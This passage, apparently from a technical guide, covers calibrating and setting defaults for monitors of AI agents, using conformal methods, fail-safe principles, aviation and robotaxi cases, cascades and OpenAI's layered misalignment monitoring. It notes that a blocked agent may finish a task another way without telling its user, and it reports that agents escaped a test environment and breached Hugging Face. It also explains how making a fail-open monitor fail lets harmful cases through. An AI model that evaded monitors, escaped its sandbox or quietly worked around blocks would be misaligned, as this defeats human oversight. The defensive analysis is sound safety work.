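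The team should allow cases scoring below 0.10 and block those scoring 0.80 or higher. The monitor then allows or blocks 3,422 of the 4,000 harmless cases (about 86% coverage) and 825 of the 1,000 harmful ones. Nearly all real traffic is harmless, so the team can expect about 86% coverage in use too. Out of 20,000 ordinary cases a day, about 2,900 would go to the fallback.

A team using only the raw counts would allow everything below 0.30, because 19 misses in 1,000 is under 2%. If it used an ordinary 95% bound without correcting for the ten attempts, it would choose 0.20, where that bound is 1.8%. With 5,000 harmful cases and the same 1.1% share of misses, the corrected bound at 0.20 would fall to about 1.5%, which would make 0.20 a legitimate choice and raise coverage to 92%.

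The 2% limit applies only to the monitor's verdicts. The fallback receives 17.5% of the harmful cases, and if it is a reviewer who misses half of those, the system lets through nearly another 9% of all harmful cases.

### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a less demanding method. For misses, it picks the highest lower cut-off that satisfies

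(misses + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ tolerated miss rate,

where *n* is the number of harmful calibration cases. The extra 1 assumes the worst about the next harmful case, namely that the monitor will miss it. In the invented example, 19 misses give 20/1,001, just under 2%, so the team can allow everything below 0.30. The same calculation for false alarms lets it block from 0.70, and coverage rises from 86% to 95%.

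Conformal risk control gives higher coverage but a weaker guarantee. The binomial procedure limits the chance that a team's own cut-off misses too many harmful cases. Conformal risk control, like conformal p-values, limits the error rate averaged over both the calibration data and the new case (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). If many teams each drew 1,000 harmful cases and set the cut-off so that exactly 19 fell below it, 95% of them would have true miss rates between about 1.2% and 3%. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied conformal risk control to tumour images with a tolerance of 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share of tumour pixels missed averaged 9.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, so some splits exceeded the tolerance. The binomial bound is more useful to an operator who will rely on one cut-off for a year.

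The proof also requires that a more cautious cut-off never makes the measured loss worse. Misses as a share of all harmful cases meet this condition, because lowering the cut-off can't add a miss. But the error rate on answered cases can rise. If 2 of 100 answers are wrong and a more cautious cut-off removes 50 correct ones, the error rate doubles to 4%. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when a loss doesn't meet the condition, the guarantee can fail by almost any amount.

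*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the guarantee to this error rate, with a correction that depends on how far the chosen cut-off moves when one calibration case is removed. In a test on ImageNet with 1,000 calibration images and a target of 90% accuracy, the correction was only 0.6 points. It raised accuracy from slightly below the target to slightly above it.

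### The assumption that fails out of range

Both methods assume that the calibration cases and the new case come from the same population. The binomial bound estimates how often the monitor misses harmful cases from the population that supplied the calibration data. The conformal guarantee holds only if the new case is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. Out-of-range cases break both assumptions, and the calculation does not reveal this. For example, Google DeepMind's plain-average probe missed almost every attack when the prompts were long. A bound calculated from short prompts would have been valid only for short prompts, however many were used.

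The possible damage depends on the total-variation distance between the two populations, which is the largest difference between them in the share of cases that fall into any one category, however the category is defined. It ranges from 0 for identical populations to 1 for populations with nothing in common. If the new case is independent of the calibration data, conformal risk control's average miss rate can exceed the tolerated rate by at most this distance. At a distance of 0.1, a guaranteed average miss rate of at most 2% becomes at most 12%. The distance between short prompts and prompts of 900,000 tokens is 1, so there is no guarantee. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove a more general bound, which adds up the distances for the individual calibration cases.

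### Reweighting for a known shift

If the team knows how the population has changed, it can give more weight to the kinds of calibration cases that have become more common. Suppose that 800 of the 1,000 harmful cases in the invented example were in English and 200 in Spanish, and that half of all future harmful cases will be in Spanish. Each English case gets a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each Spanish case a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5.

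| Allow below | English misses | Spanish misses | Unweighted miss rate | Weighted miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 2 | 3 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| 0.20 | 3 | 8 | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| 0.30 | 7 | 12 | 1.9% | 3.4% |

The conformal cut-off therefore has to move from 0.30 to 0.10.

Reweighting assumes that only the mix of cases has changed, so that harmful Spanish cases look as they did before and "harmful" still means the same thing. The team also needs to know the weights. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest estimating them with a classifier trained to distinguish calibration cases from new, unlabelled ones, but they leave the effect of errors in those estimates to later work. The weights are harder to estimate when harm is rare, because almost all the unlabelled traffic is harmless and the team may learn little from it about how the harmful cases have changed.

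There must also be calibration cases of every kind that now occurs. The full rule adds the new case's own weight, *w*, as if it were a miss:

(weighted misses + *w*)/(total calibration weight + *w*) ≤ tolerated miss rate.

With a total calibration weight of 1,000 and a tolerance of 2%, no cut-off satisfies this once *w* exceeds about 20, even if the monitor missed nothing in calibration. The method then uses its most cautious setting, which here means never allowing the case based on the monitor's output. A language with no calibration cases has no finite weight, so reweighting can't help there.

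### Abstaining under an arbitrary shift

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) considers what a classifier can guarantee when new cases may be anything, including cases chosen by an attacker. A classifier that must answer every case can guarantee nothing, because the new cases may be unlike any training example, or may be many copies of one familiar-looking case that it gets wrong. A single copy of that case looks normal, so the algorithm needs the new cases together, but not their labels.

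The Rejectron algorithm starts by training an ordinary classifier. It then searches for a second classifier of the same type that agrees with the original on the training data but disagrees with it on many of the new cases. The training data can't show which of the two is right, so Rejectron abstains wherever they disagree and searches again. It stops when it can't find another such classifier. If the original were still wrong on many of the remaining cases, the true labelling rule would itself meet the search criteria, and the search would have found it.

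Rejectron guarantees few errors on the new cases and few abstentions on cases like the old ones. Its abstention rate on new cases can exceed the rate on old cases by as much as the total-variation distance between the two populations, so it may abstain on every new case if the populations don't overlap. In a handwriting experiment, a variant of the algorithm learned from lower-case letters only and then received a mixture of lower-case and capital letters. It was highly accurate on the letters it accepted, and most of those it rejected were capitals.

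The earlier impossibility results concerned detectors that learn from familiar cases alone. Rejectron avoids them by also using unlabelled new cases, but this makes it less useful for a monitor that must judge each command as it arrives. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a daily run that flags rejected cases for inspection, which can reveal a problem but can't undo a deletion. They also assume that the correct label for each input stays the same, so the guarantee doesn't cover changes to what is allowed.

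Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, give each abstention a fixed cost *a*, where an error costs 1. Their algorithm considers every classifier that fits the training data and chooses its abstentions to minimise the worst loss that any of them could imply. The expected loss per case is at most

*a* × distance + 2*d* log₂(3*n*)/*n*,

where *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of the classifier's complexity, and *n* is the number of labelled training examples and also of unlabelled new cases. If an abstention costs 0.05 and the distance is 0.2, the shift adds at most 0.01 to the loss. The other term is the usual cost of learning from limited data, and for large networks it makes the bound impractical. With a VC dimension of one million, bringing that term down to 0.01 would take about seven billion labelled examples. The actual loss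 may be far below the bound, but the theorem doesn't promise that.

*Learning When to Stop* (2026) describes related research in which the algorithm can abstain on an entire new population instead of on individual cases. An operator can similarly withdraw a monitor from all web browser clicks until someone has tested it on them.

### Abstention under shift in practice

Most deployed systems have no such algorithm and abstain when confidence is low. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested classifiers under artificial shifts and on cancer images from a hospital system that had supplied no training data. As the shift grew, accuracy at a given coverage fell further below what an ideal ranking would achieve. Abstention no longer picked out the hard cases, and the classifiers became "over-confidently wrong". Rescaling the confidence scores improved their calibration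 but didn't close the gap, because the gap depends on how the scores rank the cases. The paper recommends combining abstention with a better ranking or a separate check for shift.

Missing evidence causes a similar failure. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) gave a Gemini model only a third of the frames from each video, and its confidence changed only modestly. More confident answers were still more often right, but a fixed confidence cut-off would hardly have increased abstention. The paper proposes making answers conditional on the evidence itself, which would work like the earlier check for unresolved variables in commands.

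### Unequal effects

Average accuracy can also hide a group for which abstaining does little good. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied five image and text datasets on which classifiers tend to learn misleading shortcuts. Average accuracy rose on all five as the classifiers abstained more. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, cutting coverage to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the next worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell.

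Raising the confidence cut-off can make a classifier's remaining answers less accurate for groups on which it does badly. Its mistakes on these groups are often high-confidence, so a higher cut-off removes low-confidence correct answers and keeps the wrong ones. In chest X-rays, for example, a classifier can learn to recognise fluid around the lungs by the tube that doctors insert to drain it. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, who may be the ones still waiting for a diagnosis.

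Jones and colleagues found that abstaining helped every group once they had trained the classifier to be similarly accurate across groups before any abstention. This training requires knowing which group each example belongs to. An operator who can't retrain the monitor can at least measure each group separately. In the invented example, the cut-off of 0.30 has a miss rate of 1.9% overall, but 0.9% in English and 6% in Spanish. Separate cut-offs would make the miss rates more equal but lead to more abstentions in Spanish. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that uneven rejection can be harmful, and they prefer collecting more varied training data, even when it costs more.

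### Measuring over-commitment and over-abstention

Test cases in which abstaining is the right answer can show whether a system abstains when it should. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CliniCARE-Bench*, built 750 questions about hospital records, which a system can answer with "yes", "no", "lack of data" or "medically ambiguous". They measure two errors:

- over-commitment rate = definite verdicts on cases that call for abstention / all cases that call for abstention;
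- over-abstention rate = abstentions on cases with a definite answer / all cases with a definite answer.

A system that always abstains has an over-commitment rate of 0% and an over-abstention rate of 100%, so neither rate means much alone. Unreadable replies count towards neither rate and need to be counted separately.

All 16 AI systems tested had a higher rate of over-commitment (21% to 55%) than of over-abstention (7% to 17%). One patient's record contained no test of the abdominal fluid for infection, so the question couldn't be answered from it. Thirteen systems still gave a definite verdict, with stated confidence between 78% and 100%, so a confidence cut-off of 75% would have accepted all 13 verdicts. The reference answers came mostly from a vote among three AI models. Clinicians agreed with 64 of the 70 they checked, so some of the apparent errors may be errors in the reference answers.

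*MiniVer-V* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims about short videos, calls over-commitment the "overconfidence rate" and adds abstention precision, the share of abstentions that were justified. Precision depends on the share of cases that call for abstention. Claude Opus 5 over-committed on 32% of the cases in CliniCARE-Bench that called for abstention and over-abstained on 10.5% of the others. If only 1 case in 100 called for abstention, about 6% of its abstentions would be justified at the same rates, and most of the cases sent to a fallback would be ones the system could have decided.

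The reason for an abstention also matters. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) found that a panel of language-model judges gave a one-sided verdict in 6 of 35 cases with insufficient evidence and 28 of 150 with conflicting evidence. The rates are similar, but more evidence can resolve only the insufficient cases. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) points out that a verdict of "insufficient evidence" may come from the judge or from a validation rule that overrode it. If the log doesn't record which, a team may adjust the judge's threshold when it needs to change the rule.

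## Whether the default should favour one side

Chow's rule, minimax regret and the methods for setting cut-offs all need data, such as a range for the base rate or a set of labelled cases. A new monitor often goes into service before anyone has this data. Its designers can then adopt a rule that settles every doubtful case the same way unless someone argues for an exception. Computer security and nuclear engineering both favour blocking, though for different reasons.

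### Permission and exclusion

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists eight principles for designing secure systems. One is "fail-safe defaults", which the paper credits to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965. Under this principle, a system refuses all access by default, and its rules specify who may have access to what, rather than who may not.

Saltzer and Schroeder's main argument is that a mistake in a permission rule tends to refuse access, which people detect quickly, while a mistake in an exclusion rule tends to grant access, which may go unnoticed in normal use. Suppose a hospital keeps a list of staff who may open patients' records. If an administrator leaves a nurse off the list by mistake, she can't do her work and complains the same morning. If the hospital instead lets anyone open the records except people on an exclusion list, and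 the administrator forgets to add an employee who has just been dismissed, nobody complains, because only that employee could notice the mistake and has no reason to report it.

They also argue that in a large system the designers will have given some objects too little thought, and that refusal is safer for those. This applies to out-of-range cases, which nobody has tested. A monitor works by permission if it allows only cases that lie within the validated range and have a low score. If it instead allows everything except high scores, it works by exclusion, and will also allow any unfamiliar case that happens to score low.

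The argument that wrong blocks are easier to notice than misses applies less well when nobody knows about the block and can object to it. A job applicant may never find out that a filter discarded the application. An AI agent that is blocked may finish the task some other way without telling its user. Wrong blocks of this kind are as hard to notice as misses, and the operator will find them only by reviewing blocked cases.

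Saltzer and Schroeder call their principles warnings, not absolute rules. If a design violates one, they recommend a careful review to make sure that the resulting trouble is accounted for or unimportant. On that reading, the principle puts the burden of argument on whoever wants to let doubtful cases through, but they may be able to meet it.

### Protection systems and spurious trips

A nuclear power plant's protection system monitors quantities such as temperature and pressure and shuts the reactor down if one passes a limit. In the United States, the law requires this system to favour shutdown. Criterion 23 of the Atomic Energy Commission's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* requires it to fail into a safe state, or into another state that the designers have shown to be acceptable.

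Many nuclear reactors use gravity to shut down when the power fails. Electromagnets hold up control rods, which absorb the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. Without power, the magnets release the rods, which drop into the core and stop the reaction within seconds. Refineries and chemical plants use similar arrangements, such as a valve that a spring closes when the power is lost. Their alarm circuits often carry a steady current during normal operation, so that a broken wire sets off the alarm instead of disabling it.

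The drawback of defaulting to shutdown is the spurious trip, a shutdown when nothing dangerous is happening. A faulty sensor or a loose wire can cause one. The plant loses production, and the shutdown and restart have their own hazards and put strain on equipment that can damage it.

Plants can reduce spurious trips while keeping a default that favours tripping if they install several sensors and combine their signals by vote. Suppose each sensor wrongly signals a trip on 1% of days and misses 1% of real emergencies, and that the sensors fail independently.

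| What triggers a trip | Days with a spurious trip | Emergencies missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A single sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Any one of three sensors | about 3% | 0.0001% |
| Any two of three sensors | about 0.03% | about 0.03% |
| All three sensors | 0.0001% | about 3% |

With three sensors, acting on any single signal leans most strongly towards tripping, but it causes a spurious trip on about 11 days a year. Requiring two of the three signals makes both spurious and missed trips more than 30 times rarer than with one sensor. A team arguing over which way a single monitor should lean might therefore do better to add two more.

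The calculation fails if one cause affects all the sensors at once. Three monitors trained on the same data have this problem, just as ensembles do.

The nuclear rule also depends on having a safe state. A reactor that has shut down still needs cooling, but it is far less dangerous than one running out of control. Other systems have no such state.

### What a door lock protects

Manufacturers sell electric door locks with either default. A "fail-safe" lock, the kind an office door needs, requires current to stay locked, so a power cut unlocks it. A "fail-secure" lock, the kind a vault needs, requires current to unlock, so it stays locked during a power cut.

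In the lock trade, "fail-safe" means that the door opens, while in computer security it means that the system refuses access. Neither usage is wrong, because the first is meant to protect people and the second to protect information. An installer can switch some locks from one default to the other in a few seconds by moving two screws, but must know what is behind the door to determine which setting is safe.

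Sometimes a better design avoids having to favour one side. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit, which protects both the goods and the people by letting people out but not in. A monitor's designers can look for a similar division. For example, if a coding agent's monitor is down, the agent might continue to read the project's files but wait to delete any.

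### The stall warning on Air France 447

An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. The Airbus A330 sounds a warning when the measured angle passes a threshold. On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris stalled and fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board.

In its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), France's air-accident investigation authority, the BEA, traced the start of the accident to the airspeed probes, which ice crystals had probably blocked. The aircraft had three independent speed measurements and could reject one that differed from the other two, but ice can affect every probe at once. The autopilot disconnected, the aircraft lost its automatic protection against stalls, and the two copilots in the cockpit failed to control the flight path.

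The stall warning still worked at that point, but the sensors that measure the angle need enough air flowing past them. If all three measured speeds are below 60 knots, the aircraft's computers treat the angle readings as invalid and the warning can't sound. The BEA says this rule is meant in particular to prevent spurious warnings. The captain returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the first false speed readings. Within seconds, all the recorded speeds became invalid and the warning stopped, although the aircraft was still stalled, according to ATC Network's *Initial accident investigation report on the Airbus A330-203 flight AF 447*, a reprint of an early BEA note.

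Silencing the stall warning when its readings were unreliable was less cautious than it seems, because the pilots couldn't tell whether the system had detected no stall or couldn't check for one. The cut-off could also mislead a pilot who responded correctly. Lowering the nose is the way out of a stall, but as this raised the measured speed past 60 knots, the warning could start again, as though lowering the nose had caused the stall.

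Railways have the opposite rule. If a signal shows no light, the driver must treat it as "danger" and stop. Pilots can't stop in mid-air, but if they had seen a message that the stall warning was unavailable, they would at least have known not to rely on its silence. The BEA found that the crew's display listed the consequences of the failure, such as the loss of the autopilot, but never identified the rejected speed readings as their cause. The magazine Flying reports that the BEA recommended a review of how the stall warning works at very low speeds.

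The cut-off was only part of what went wrong. Before it took effect, the warning had sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report* the pilots never referred to it. The Flight Safety Foundation concludes that they either believed the warnings were spurious or mistook the aircraft's shaking for a sign of excessive speed. The BEA found that crews in earlier incidents had also tended to dismiss stall warnings as spurious. At cruising altitude, moderate turbulence can set off a brief warning that calls for no action, and the BEA considered that such warnings damage the credibility of one that crews rarely hear. The designers therefore had good reason to suppress spurious warnings, but their rule also suppressed a correct one.

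The BEA also questioned how the A330's flight director, a pair of bars on the display that guide the pilot's steering, resumes after a failure. The bars disappear when the speed readings disagree but return by themselves once the readings are consistent again, whereas the autopilot, once disconnected, stays off until a pilot switches it back on. On Air France 447 the bars disappeared and returned several times. The BEA thought that each return could have made them more credible and that they may have influenced the pilot's response to the stall warning. The designers of a monitor also have to decide whether it resumes by itself after a failure, even if its default favours blocking.

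### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it moved off again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), filed with the US road-safety regulator, describes the manoeuvre as an attempt to minimise safety risks and other disruption after a collision. The software selected a response based on features such as the point of impact and the apparent severity. The car would pull over in many cases and stay where it was in others. In this case, the software misclassified the collision as a side impact and made the car pull over.

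Engineers call the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the term means only that the vehicle is stable and stopped, and that the risk need not be minimal. His paper draws on two investigations that Cruise commissioned, and he recommends assuming that both present the company as favourably as possible. Even so, one of them found that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

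There were reasons to pull over. A car stopped in a traffic lane may cause a second collision, and Smart Cities Dive reports that people complained about stranded Cruise cars almost from the start of the service in 2022 and accused the cars of interfering with emergency vehicles. Koopman suggests that this criticism may have influenced the design. Strandings were conspicuous, whereas Cruise estimated that this fault could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury only once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. A company that adjusts its default in response to complaints can easily make a rare and much worse error more likely.

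Remote staff had a video connection to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already moving. Koopman argues that waiting briefly for them would have been justified, and that the car should not have moved while it was unclear where anyone nearby was, including under the car. Cruise updated its software so that a car in the same situation would stay still.

Staying still isn't always right after a collision, since the car might be blocking an ambulance. But a car that waits a few seconds can still pull over afterwards, and the harm from dragging someone can't be undone. Applying Saltzer and Schroeder's principle to the pull-over itself would have helped, because the car would then have needed positive evidence that the road around and beneath it was clear before it moved. Instead, the designers treated pulling over as the safe response and let the car do it without anyone's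 permission.

### Objections to blocking by default

People may switch off a monitor that stops too much. Saltzer and Schroeder were aware of this, and another of their principles, "psychological acceptability", requires protection that is easy enough for people to use routinely and correctly. Suppose a strict monitor would catch 95% of harmful cases, but 30% of users switch it off. If harmful cases are spread evenly among users, it catches 0.95 × 0.70 = 66.5% of them. If a lenient monitor would catch 80% and only 5% of users switch it off, it catches 76%. The strict monitor does better only if fewer than 20% of its users switch it off.

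The figures are invented, and the real share of users who would switch a monitor off is hard to predict. The earlier incidents that the BEA studied show that experienced professionals can come to distrust a warning, and a warning works only if someone believes it. This evidence from aviation applies more closely to monitors that warn people or ask for their approval than to monitors that block actions, because a block that people can't remove works even if they think it is mistaken.

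Defenders of blocking can also reply that annoyance depends on more than the number of blocks. A block annoys the user less if it comes with a reason and a way to proceed. A narrow exception, such as permission for one command, gives the user an alternative to switching the whole monitor off. An employer can remove the off switch, but employees may then move their work to an unmonitored tool.

The other objection is that blocking can itself cause harm. Saltzer and Schroeder count denial of use as one of three kinds of security violation, alongside unauthorised release and unauthorised modification of information. A fail-closed default reduces the risk of release and modification but increases the risk of denial. It also lets a saboteur stop everyone's work by making the monitor fail. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that experienced users of most systems knew at least one way to crash the system.

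Another of their principles, "least common mechanism", partly answers the objection. Under this principle, users should share as little machinery as possible. If each customer has a separate share of the monitor's capacity, a customer who overloads their share blocks only their own work. Separate shares don't help in an ordinary outage that affects all customers, and for some services even a short interruption is unacceptable. The objection succeeds for a monitor that screens calls to an emergency line, which should put doubtful calls through by default.

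### Objections to allowing by default

When a fail-open monitor crashes, work continues as usual. Users have nothing to complain about, so the failure may last for weeks unless something else detects it.

A fail-open default also gives people another way to get a harmful case past a monitor. Instead of making the case look harmless, they can make the monitor fail or submit a case it can't classify reliably. As people discover this, harmful cases will make up a larger share of those that reach the default, so a base rate measured earlier will be too low. Making a fail-closed monitor fail causes disruption but doesn't get the harmful case through.

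This is a strong argument for blocking when someone would gain from the failure, but a weaker one when the failure would be an accident. Ice crystals form whether or not a stall warning is working, and a coding agent that misreads a path isn't looking for a gap in its monitor. For accidents, the team can compare the consequences of the two errors without assuming that its default will change how often accidents happen.

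The usual reply to both problems is to let cases through but record them. Saltzer and Schroeder call this "compromise recording" and compare it to a strong padlock on a flimsy filing cabinet. A thief can get in only by damaging the cabinet, so the next user will discover the theft. A fail-open system can raise an alarm whenever the monitor stops working, and reviewers can examine a sample of what went through.

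An alarm works well for a crash because software can detect it immediately. Sampling is slower. Suppose the system allows ten harmful cases a day and reviewers examine a random 1% of all the cases it allows. Even if they recognise every harmful case they see, they have about a 10% chance of seeing one on a given day. They need about 30 days for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, and by then the system has allowed about 300 harmful cases.

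Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that recording would work well in computers, because a clever attacker can undo both the damage and the record of it. Keeping the log on a separate system makes that harder. But a record is useful only if someone can still act on it. A company can change a stolen password and an army can replace a stolen plan, but a hospital can't make leaked medical records private again.

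### A separate default for each kind of action

If the value of a record depends on whether the harm can be undone, it makes little sense for the default to favour the same side for every action. The default can instead depend on how severe the harm from each error would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether the system has a safe state in which to wait.

| Doubtful case | If the system holds back | If it wrongly goes ahead | Default |
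| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An agent deletes files that have no backup | The files stay where they are | Permanent loss | Block |
| An agent edits a file with saved earlier versions | A short delay | Someone restores the file | Allow and record |
| A caller contacts an emergency line | Help may come too late | An operator loses some time | Put the call through |
| A reactor's protection system loses power | Lost production | Possible damage to the core | Shut down |
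| A car has just hit something | Blocked traffic, perhaps a second collision | Further injury | Stay still and call for help |

A monitor can cause irreversible harm by wrongly blocking an action as well as by wrongly allowing one. A patient may die because a monitor blocked an emergency call, for example, though people often use "irreversible" only for harmful actions that a monitor allows. If both errors are minor and reversible, as with the edited file, it hardly matters which side the default favours, and the team can decide from the base rates and how much harm each error does.

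An aircraft in a stall doesn't fit the table, because it has no safe state and the flight continues whether or not the warning sounds. In such cases designers can sometimes provide a reduced service. For example, when a traffic-light controller detects conflicting signals, it switches the whole junction to flashing lights, so drivers can still cross but know to take care. A stall warning that has lost its speed readings could similarly indicate that it is unavailable.

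Setting a default for each kind of action shifts some of the difficulty to identifying the kind. Cruise had such a scheme, with different responses for different types of collision, and it failed because the software misidentified the type. A more careful scheme would use the default for the most harmful type that it can't yet rule out. The Cruise car would then have stayed still until it had established that nobody was underneath.

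Reversibility also changes with time and circumstances. An agent that copies a confidential file into a shared folder can undo this by deleting the copy, but only until somebody opens it. A series of edits that are easy to undo one by one may be impossible to untangle after a week of other work on the same files. A default set for a single action can't account for this unless the monitor also looks at what came before it.

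A team can't write a rule for a tool that doesn't exist yet, so it needs a default for actions it hasn't listed. The case for blocking by default is strongest for these actions, because nobody has given them enough thought and a block that reports what it stopped draws attention to the missing rule. Blocking should not be the default if waiting would do serious harm. The team can usually tell whether it would from the kind of service it runs, even when it knows nothing about the new tool.

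### Who bears the cost and who decides

A comparison of the two errors leaves out whom they harm. When a driverless car stays in a traffic lane, it obstructs other drivers and emergency crews, and the company gets bad publicity. When the car moves with someone underneath it, it harms that person. Cruise chose between the two, and the pedestrian had no say. Koopman notes that California's Department of Motor Vehicles had asked Cruise to scale back its operations after an earlier crash with a fire truck. The department didn't suspend the company's permits until three weeks after the collision with the pedestrian. In the nuclear industry, the regulator sets which side the default favours before a plant may operate, which gives the public some protection but makes the rule slower to change.

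One proposal would let the people a miss would harm decide whether to allow doubtful cases. A programmer could then accept a risk to her own scratch files but not to her customers' records. This works when those people are few and known in advance, but not when they include every pedestrian in San Francisco. The people a wrong block would harm also have a claim to be consulted. If patients alone chose the default for access to their medical records, they might choose rules so strict that a doctor could not open an unconscious patient's file.

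Saltzer and Schroeder recommend "separation of privilege", in which a mechanism needs two keys that different people can hold, as with safe-deposit boxes in a bank. A company could apply this to the monitor's settings, so that changing the default from blocking to allowing requires the consent of both the team that wants its work to continue and the team responsible for any harm. This procedure doesn't settle disagreements between the teams, and until they agree, the monitor keeps its existing default, whoever chose it.

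## Deciding what happens after the monitor abstains

When a monitor abstains on a case, the system's simplest options are to allow it or block it. Other responses fall between these, and each depends on conditions that designers can check in advance.

| Response | When it is sound |
| --- | --- |
| Ask a person | The person sees the relevant facts, can judge such cases and answers in time |
| Pass the case to a stronger, slower monitor | That monitor has passed tests on such cases, and the action can wait |
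| Hold the case and gather more evidence | A particular missing fact would settle it, and someone can obtain that fact |
| Run with reduced permissions or in an isolated copy | The restrictions prevent the harm in question, and the work is still useful under them |
| Proceed, but log for later review | Someone can undo the harm, and reviewers will read the log while that is still possible |
| Stop the whole process | One problem affects many cases at once, and stopping is safe |

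When a monitor abstains on a command like `rm -rf "$VAR"`, the best response is usually to gather more evidence, because a program can quickly look up the path stored in the variable. Asking a person first achieves little if they can't see the path either. Once the path is known, many of these cases no longer need a reviewer.

Running the command in an isolated copy of the project shows which files it would delete, and someone can then decide whether to run it on the real files. But a copy doesn't prevent leaks if it contains real passwords and has an internet connection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes stricter isolation for models in training, with restricted privileges, virtual machines and no live internet access. OpenAI adopted much of this after July 2026, when its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.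 The company concluded that it shouldn't rely on isolation alone, so a command run in isolation still needs a monitor.

### How errors combine in a cascade

Passing doubtful cases to a stronger monitor creates a cascade, a series of monitors usually ordered from least to most compute-intensive. In a common design, which Claude Code's permission classifier uses, the second stage checks only what the first stage flags.

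Take a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. The first monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. The second catches 90% of the harmful actions it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | First monitor alone | Both in sequence | Second monitor alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions the second monitor reads | 0 | 50,085 | 1,000,000 |
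| Harmful actions caught | 90 | 81 | 90 |
| Harmful actions missed | 10 | 19 | 10 |
| Harmless actions flagged | 49,995 | about 500 | 9,999 |

The second stage removes 99% of the false alarms. It never receives the ten harmful actions that the first stage missed, and it adds nine misses of its own. If *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the catch rates of the two stages and *f*₁ and *f*₂ their false-alarm rates, then

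catch rate of the cascade = *c*₁*c*₂, and false-alarm rate = *f*₁*f*₂.

These formulas hold only if the team measures *c*₂ and *f*₂ on cases the first stage flagged. Harmless cases in that group tend to look suspicious, so the second monitor will probably do worse on them than on ordinary traffic. If it wrongly flags 10% of them instead of 1%, the cascade flags about 5,000 harmless actions.

The first stage should therefore use a lower threshold for flagging. It might then catch 99 of the 100 harmful actions and flag 20% of the harmless ones. The cascade would catch about 89 of the harmful actions, but the second monitor would have to read about 200,000 actions, four times as many as before.

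If the first monitor sends only cases with middling scores for further review, as in Kramár and colleagues' system, that review can't correct the first monitor's confident errors, whether it blocked a harmless case or missed a harmful one.

### OpenAI's layered monitoring

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes a larger cascade, with four automated layers followed by a human response. The cascade is meant to detect unauthorised or otherwise unintended behaviour by the company's most capable models early enough for people to intervene.

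The first layer consists of activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal numbers. OpenAI tuned them to catch as much as possible, accepting false alarms as a result. A random 5% of the activity they don't flag also goes to the next layer, according to NDTV Profit.

The sample includes very few of the harmful actions that the first monitor misses. In the invented cascade above, that monitor passes 949,915 actions, ten of them harmful. If the million actions were a day's traffic, a 5% sample would include one of those ten every two days on average. The sample is more useful for measuring how well the probes work. OpenAI takes it because it is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, according to Diario TI's Spanish-language report *OpenAI*.

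Over 30 days, the hypothetical first monitor would miss 300 harmful actions, and the 5% sample would contain about 15 of them. A second monitor with a 90% catch rate would flag 13 or 14. Dividing that count by 0.05 × 0.9 gives an estimate of roughly 300 misses. But the second monitor would also flag about 14,000 harmless actions in the sample, so someone would have to pick out the real misses before making the estimate. The estimate would still leave out harmful actions that both monitors tend to miss.

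Two kinds of traffic skip the probes and go straight to the next layer. One is reinforcement learning on the most advanced models, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The other is the internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A probe therefore can't filter out a harmful case in this traffic before it reaches the later layers. This requires more reading, about 20 times as much in the invented example.

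The next layer is a language model that reviews the monitored agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigative agent reconstructs what happened. This investigator can read the monitored agent's earlier history and run code in isolation. For sensitive workloads, a further layer compares the conversation with network logs and other outside records before deciding whether to alert a person. These later layers gather new evidence as well as reassessing what was already collected.

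Training continues while the layers work, so the default is mostly to proceed, although OpenAI can automatically pause the affected workload for some critical alerts. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident through the strengthened system, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents' escape and more than 30 hours before the point when they had breached Hugging Face's systems. This was OpenAI's own simulation of an incident it already knew about. Diario TI notes that in the original incident, the monitors for such behaviour weren't running on the evaluations where it began.

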